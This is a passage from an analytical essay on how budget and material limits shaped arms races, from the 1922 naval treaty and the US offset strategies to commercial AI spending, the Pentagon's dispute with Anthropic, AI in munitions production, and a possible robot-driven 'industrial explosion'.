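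The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to EBSCO. Japan then gave notice that it would leave the treaty system. The battleship limits expired at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever made.

Historians disagree about whether the treaty succeeded. The Oxford scholar Hedley Bull cited it to warn later negotiators that limits on one weapon stimulate work on others. The treaty's defenders reply that it stopped the most expensive part of the race for over a decade, and that navies would have built cruisers and carriers anyway.

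Tight budgets often limited the US fleet more than the treaty did. Until the mid-1930s, the United States had not paid for enough ships to reach its treaty limits in several types of ship, and Congress had to pass a law in 1934 to authorise building up to them. Without the treaty, the US Navy would probably have completed more battleships in the 1920s, but not as many as it had planned.

### Eisenhower's nuclear weapons and the New Look

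In American defence planning, an "offset" is a technology that makes up for an enemy's advantage, usually in numbers. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), from the research organisation RAND, describes three periods when the United States is supposed to have followed a strategy of developing offsets.

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops as the United States and its main allies in Europe. President Eisenhower thought matching them would cripple the American economy, and the European allies were unwilling to pay much more. His 1953 strategy, the New Look, relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation instead. The US Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 in 1960, while the number of American nuclear warheads rose from about 1,200 to more than 18,000.

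The Soviet Union made a similar choice. It cut its forces from 5.8 million people to 3.6 million in the late 1950s, according to figures its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave in 1960, while it invested in nuclear missiles. Competition in troop numbers slowed on both sides, and nuclear competition sped up.

The threat of massive retaliation became less believable as the Soviet arsenal grew, because the Soviet Union would have destroyed American cities in response. President Kennedy replaced the policy with "flexible response", spent more on conventional forces and enlarged the army again. Gentile and colleagues add that this flexibility made it easier for the United States to begin its involvement in the Vietnam War.

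### Precision and stealth in the 1970s

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons and still had far more tanks in Europe. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973, in which some units lost 50 per cent of their strength, had shown how quickly modern weapons could destroy an armoured force. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research from 1977, told Congress that precision-guided weapons could help to deter a war "without having to compete tank for tank". Stealth aircraft, better sensors and faster command networks were part of the same effort.

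Andrew Marshall, a strategist who later advised the Pentagon for four decades, thought the new technology had another advantage, because trying to match it would raise the Soviet Union's costs and force it to give up something else. On this view, a state should exploit its rival's budget limit by choosing technology that is expensive to copy.

US forces first used these weapons on a large scale against Iraq in 1991 and won in six weeks with few losses. Perry took this as proof that the strategy had worked. Other analysts think the Iraqi army was too weak to be a fair test of weapons built for a war with the Soviet Union.

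### The Third Offset

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced an initiative, soon known as the Third Offset, that his deputy, Robert Work, led. China and Russia by then had precise long-range missiles of their own, and Work wanted AI and autonomous systems to restore the American lead. A 2011 law capped the defence budget at the time, and Work complained of a "frustrating and challenging budget environment".

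Work said the Pentagon would seek $12 billion to $15 billion for these technologies in its 2017 budget, according to Duck of Minerva's *The Self Fulfilling Prophecy of High Tech War* (2015). That was a modest share of the total request, between 2 and 3 per cent.

The Third Offset did more to change priorities than to deliver weapons. Gentile and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say whether it has countered Chinese and Russian strengths, but that its main ideas became official policy in the 2018 National Defense Strategy. In April 2017 Work also signed the memo that created Project Maven, and the targeting software used against Iran later grew out of that project.

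### Did tight money cause the turn to technology?

If a tight budget causes a country to shift to new technology, the shift should begin after the budget tightens and weaken when funding recovers. The three offset strategies fit this pattern to very different degrees.

The United States in the 1950s is the best example of a tight budget leading a state to rely on weapons instead of troops. President Eisenhower gave cost as a reason for choosing nuclear weapons over troops, and the army grew again when President Kennedy spent more. But President Truman had ordered much of the country's capacity for making nuclear weapons before Eisenhower took office, some of it during the Korean War spending boom. The tight budget therefore explains the smaller army better than it explains the large nuclear arsenal.

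The Pentagon started researching precision weapons in the early 1970s, while defence spending was falling after Vietnam. It bought the weapons in large numbers during the buildup that peaked in 1987. The tight budget may have encouraged the research, but without the later increase the United States would have had far fewer of the weapons by 1991.

China's missiles and progress in AI explain the Third Offset better than the spending caps do. Between 1995 and 2000, war games run with the Pentagon's long-range planning office already included unmanned and partly autonomous vehicles fighting a country modelled on a rising China. Work was writing about unmanned combat aircraft in 2007 and 2008, when defence budgets were high. Interest in military AI also grew after 2017, when the Pentagon had more money. The caps may have helped win support for a cheaper way to keep ahead.

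Even the idea of a series of three offsets needs some caution. Nobody in the 1950s used the term "First Offset". Gentile and colleagues explain that Work's team told the story of the earlier offsets partly to win support for its own plan, and a former senior intelligence official they interviewed called that story a useful "myth". The Pentagon's own reformers picked these cases, so they are limited evidence that tight budgets reliably produce better technology.

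### What the cases have in common, and what is different about AI

| Case | Limit | Response | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1909 | German gun production, which Britain expected to grow | Eight new capital ships instead of two | Faster at sea |
| Germany, 1909–1914 | Weak taxes and the army's needs | Money moved from ships to soldiers | Slower at sea, faster on land |
| Germany, 1936–1939 | Steel, foreign currency and ammunition | Rationing, then war | Slower arms output, possibly an earlier war |
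| Washington Treaty, 1922 | Strained budgets | A shared limit on battleships | Much slower in battleships; competition moved to cruisers, submarines and aircraft |
| US, 1950s | Eisenhower's budget ceiling | Nuclear weapons instead of troops | Slower in troops, faster in nuclear weapons |
| US, 1970s | Falling budgets, then rising ones | Precision weapons and stealth | Research began in the lean years; fielding sped up when money returned |
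| US, 2014 | Legal caps on spending | AI and autonomy | More attention to AI, but few new weapons at first |

In these cases, states that hit a limit most often redirected their efforts, and the limit seldom slowed the whole competition for long. This pattern may partly reflect which cases historians write about, since a race that ended quietly because the states ran out of money would attract less attention than one that led to a war or a new weapon.

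Britain's eighth dreadnought cost roughly as much as its first, so halving the budget would have meant about half as many ships. Military AI differs from battleships and bombs because its software costs almost nothing to copy. A budget cut could stop an army from developing a program that recognises tanks, or from buying the drones to run it on, but once the army has both, the cut hardly limits how many of those drones can use the program.

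A lead in AI is also easier to lose because trained models are easy to copy. If a German spy had stolen the plans of a British dreadnought in 1909, Germany would still have needed Krupp's factories and three years to build one. A state that steals a trained AI model can run it as soon as it has suitable computers.

Military AI also differs from earlier arms races in who funds the technology. CNA's *AI and Autonomy* notes that the Pentagon paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets, but not for most of the technology behind the third. When the Reichstag moved money from ships to soldiers, German battleship development had no other large customer at home. If Congress cuts the Pentagon's AI budget, commercial laboratories will keep developing AI, so military adoption will slow much more than capability.

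An agreement like the Washington Naval Treaty would also be harder to write for AI, because AI is much harder to count than battleships. In 1909 Dawson could learn a good deal by looking at a shipyard from the ice, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether the software being trained there is for civilian or military use.

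## Can commercial AI or automated factories get round these limits?

Defence budgets have little influence on how fast AI itself improves, because companies and their investors pay for most of the work. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes the AI company xAI) expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The first four are spending nearly three times as much as they did two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

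The Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems in fiscal 2027. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that $46 billion of this was for a "sovereign AI arsenal", mostly government-owned computing centres. The $46 billion was in the stalled reconciliation bill.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five technology firms, 2026 | up to $828 billion |
| Four of those firms, July to September 2026 | over $210 billion |
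| Pentagon request for AI and joint command systems, fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion |
| The same request without the computing centres | $12.5 billion |

The quarterly figure comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, the four firms spend as much as the Pentagon's $58.5 billion request in less than four weeks. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' AI spending, because their totals include items such as warehouses and rockets. Even if only half of the $828 billion were for AI, that would be seven times the Pentagon's request.

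A budget fight in Congress mainly affects how quickly the armed forces adopt commercial AI. If an armed force always uses AI that is five years old, its systems improve as fast as commercial ones did five years earlier, so a constant lag doesn't reduce the pace. But if stopgap budgets add three months to the lag every year, the force gains only nine months of commercial progress every 12 months.

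### What an armed force has to add to a commercial model

An officer can't paste secret intelligence into a public chatbot, so the military first needs secure computers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes plans for hardened data centres at several sites, approved for highly classified work. The Department of War also wants computing centres next to its regional headquarters and smaller ones in containers that troops can take with them. Existing buildings may not be good enough, because the newest AI hardware needs liquid cooling and much more electricity, as Clancy and Naugle point out.

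The model also needs military data. Public text and pictures probably include few infrared images of camouflaged missile launchers, so somebody has to collect those images, label them and decide who may see them. Engineers then have to connect the model to maps, radios and supply databases that different contractors built in different decades. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports a 2027 request of more than $2 billion for command-and-control licences and engineering support. This is probably mostly the same money as the $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

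Testing is harder when the product keeps changing. If a laboratory releases a new version every three months and the military takes six months to test one, soldiers will always be about two versions behind, even with no other delays.

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said they could do in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home what took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, also offers commercial models, but the official couldn't build AI agents on it or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, and the models may not have been identical. Still, a twelvefold difference suggests that access and integration were holding this official back much more than the quality of the best models.

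Training staff to use AI costs less than data centres, though it takes up staff time. In July 2026 a Pentagon team taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. Another official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly so that they learn to use the technology.

Buying the model can be slow as well. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They generally found the Pentagon an attractive customer, but its contract rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. The firms wanted quick awards and freedom to change the product during the work, whereas traditional defence contracts fix the requirements in advance. These rules have not stopped the Pentagon from signing large contracts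 with several leading laboratories since then.

### When a company refuses a military use

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After months of talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which limits defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

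Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is many times the value of the contract, yet the company has kept its restrictions, so a larger defence budget would probably not have changed its mind. Anthropic argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while Hegseth argues that the restrictions could make a military operation fail.

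The courts have split over two parallel designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

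The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. It used the model to analyse intelligence in Maven, among other things, and had stopped using it by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he has an obvious reason to say so. He also admitted that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake.

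The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies sold comparable models. A refusal would matter more if one laboratory were far ahead, or if all the laboratories ruled out the same use. Similarly, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven after employees protested, and other companies took over the work.

Companies have even less control over models that anyone can download. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted Meta's Llama model, although its licence prohibited military use. Chinese companies have much less freedom than American ones to refuse their government in public, so disputes over permitted uses probably slow the United States more than China.

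### Would a fall in AI investment slow military AI?

Relying on commercial AI makes armed forces less dependent on defence budgets but more dependent on investors. Of the five firms that Quiroz-Gutierrez covers, all but Microsoft spent more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. On 30 October, fears about this spending helped cut more than $1 trillion from the value of companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index.

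If investment halved, AI capability would probably improve more slowly. Even the Pentagon's full $58.5 billion request would replace only about a seventh of the $414 billion lost. Chinese laboratories might then catch up if their own funding held.

A slump would hurt military adoption less, because the armed forces are still years behind the best commercial AI and could spend those years learning to use existing models. It might even help them by making chips cheaper and AI engineers easier to hire. After the telecoms crash of 2001, many companies went bankrupt, but their optical fibre stayed in the ground and later users got it cheaply.

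A crash would be more damaging if it bankrupted a company that maintains an important military system, or if surviving companies dropped military versions of their models to save money. It could also affect weapons production, because Anduril and other start-ups use investors' money to develop drones and build factories before they have large orders. They might have to cut back just as Congress was delaying its own purchases.

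### Where AI could speed up a weapons factory

AI might also get round the limits on production by helping factories make more weapons. Software can test thousands of shapes for a missile body and find one with fewer parts. It can also produce the instructions a machine needs to cut a fin from a block of metal, which take a skilled programmer hours or days to write. Image recognition can check X-rays of rocket motors for cracks, and planning software can predict that a supplier will run out of connectors in four months.

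How much AI raises a factory's output depends on whether it speeds up the slowest step. Suppose a plant can cast 60 rocket motors a month, inspect 40 and fit 70 into missiles, so it finishes 40 missiles a month. Doubling the speed of inspection would raise output to 60, the casting limit, while doubling the speed of final assembly would leave it at 40.

The wait for the first missile is even harder to shorten. If a missile takes 24 months to make and AI halves the time needed for four months of that work, the wait falls only to 22 months.

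Planning the work by computer won't make propellant harden faster. Chemists could use AI to look for a new propellant that hardens sooner, but they would then have to show that it is safe and still works after years in storage. They can heat samples to make them age faster, though heat may cause reactions that wouldn't happen in a cool bunker. Materials can also run short. For many years a single American company made nearly all the country's ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of most solid rocket propellant.

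The Department of War's 2027 request suggests that officials are relying more on new plants and mines than on software to ease these limits. It includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals and $16.3 billion for a programme whose priorities include suppliers of rocket-motor parts and critical chemicals, but AI-enabled manufacturing shares a $500 million line with three other types of AI project. Another $500 million would pay for work on new explosives and propellants, including better simulation and testing. All this money was in the reconciliation bill, so the budget fight could delay new plants and mines, which AI can't replace.

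### What factories have achieved so far

In December 2025 the US Navy announced Ship OS, a $448 million programme to use Palantir's software in shipbuilding. The Navy said that in a trial at General Dynamics Electric Boat, a submarine builder, the time for a scheduling task fell from 160 hours to under ten minutes. It also said that reviews of materials at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which had taken weeks, took less than an hour.

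Those are large savings, but 160 hours is only four weeks of one person's work, and a submarine takes millions of hours of labour to build. Faster planning could still be valuable if it stops hundreds of welders from waiting for a missing valve. The test is how many submarines the yards deliver. In recent years, American yards have delivered about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year, against a goal of two.

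Factories that adopt AI may see slow results at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, used government surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity initially fell at firms that adopted AI. Firms had to change how they worked before they benefited from the software, and early adopters later grew faster. The AI in that study is much older than today's, which may be easier to use.

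The failed start of the Mesquite shell plant is a more direct warning, because its new production lines were highly automated.

New defence companies report much better results. Hadrian, which runs automated machine shops, claims to make parts up to ten times faster than traditional suppliers and to train new workers in about 30 days. Anduril claims that its Barracuda cruise missiles take half as long to make as competing missiles and need half as many parts. These figures come from the companies themselves, which are looking for orders and investors. Anduril's claim will be easier to judge once its ground-launched cruise missiles start to arrive in 2027.

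If Anduril succeeds, simple design may be a bigger reason than AI. The company says workers can assemble a Barracuda with ten ordinary tools. It also expects its large new factory in Ohio to employ about 4,000 people, so it isn't planning to automate the factory fully.

### The industrial explosion

Future AI could change production much more than today's software does. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI and robots could make industrial output double very quickly. They describe three stages.

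At first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching through a camera and telling a person with little training which bolt to tighten next. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such factories could double in number about once a year with today's physical technology and AI doing all the planning and design, and faster as methods improved. In the last stage, extremely small machines build copies of themselves within days or weeks, as living things already do.

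A one-year doubling time means machines worth $1 million must make another $1 million worth of machines in a year, after covering the cost of their energy and materials. Output would be 32 times as high after five years. The table compares this with the growth of some weapons described earlier.

| Product | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD interceptors | 96 to 400 a year over seven years (planned) | 3.4 years |
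| US 155-millimetre shells | 14,000 to 36,000 a month, 2022–2026 | about 3 years |
| Ukrainian drones | 2 million to 7 million a year, 2024–2026 | 1.1 years |
| Robot factories, as Davidson and Hadshar imagine them | not yet begun | about 1 year at first |

Ukraine's drone makers have nearly managed this pace without advanced robots. But they could buy motors, chips and batteries on world markets, where their extra demand was small compared with total supply. In an industrial explosion, the mines, power stations and chip factories would have to double too.

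If the first robot factories produced only a thousandth of a country's industrial output, they would need ten doublings, or about ten years, to match the rest of its industry. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage partly avoids this delay because it starts with the factories and workers a country already has.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. More than half the participants thought that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. Rendall and colleagues add that economic growth could speed up by a comparable amount only if it overcame limits on physical resources.

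### Energy, minerals and building time

If the energy needed for each product stays the same, electricity supply has to double whenever output does. Solar panels could in principle keep up, because a panel in a sunny place takes about a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. Factories would also need transformers, cables and batteries, all of which take time to make and install.

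Mineral supply looks harder to speed up. S&P Global has found that new mines take more than 15 years on average to go from discovery to production. Much of that time goes on permits, finance and studies, so a government that felt threatened could shorten it a great deal. Robots could also work known deposits around the clock. But unless countries had large stockpiles or found substitutes, new mines would have to open far faster than they do now to keep up with factory output that doubles every year.

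Factories take time to build even when money is plentiful and demand is urgent. Rheinmetall broke ground on a new shell factory in northern Germany in February 2024 and opened it about 18 months later, in August 2025, but still had to build up production. The AI industry faces similar delays. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

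These objections are strong against the claim that output could soon double every year, but weaker against the claim that it could grow much faster than it does today. Even doubling every three years would be extraordinary for a whole economy, since the US economy usually takes more than 25 years to double.

### What fast-growing industry would mean for war

A country whose robot factories can build either weapons or more factories has to choose which to build. Suppose two countries each start with factories that can either make 1,000 missiles or double themselves in a year. One makes missiles from the start, while the other builds only factories for three years and then only missiles.

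| Years from the start | Missiles held by the country that makes missiles at once | Missiles held by the country that builds factories first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 24,000 |

The country that invests first eventually outnumbers its rival, but it is dangerously weak for three years. The rival can see the new factories on satellite images and knows it will soon lose its lead. This creates the same commitment problem as a temporary missile shortage, but with a much larger expected change in power.

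In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if it might give the rival a decisive advantage, starting with cyberattacks and possibly going as far as attacks on data centres. Robot factories, mines and power stations would also be large, visible targets, so rivals might try to stop an industrial explosion too.

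Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that countries need secure supplies of drones as well as AI chips, and they don't rely on AI to solve the problem of weapons supply. They see dependence on Chinese drone parts as a weakness because China could stop supplying them in a war. Schmidt has a financial interest in drones because he backs the maker of the Merops interceptor, but the evidence on motors, batteries and magnets supports the argument.

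Robots would not remove this dependence quickly, because they need many of the same parts. By some estimates, a humanoid robot contains about 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, as much as 75 small drones containing 40 grams each. Ten million of these robots would need about 30,000 tonnes, a noticeable share of world output, most of which comes from China. Unless other countries build their own magnet and motor factories first, China could be in the best position to start an industrial explosion, even if an American laboratory had the better AI.
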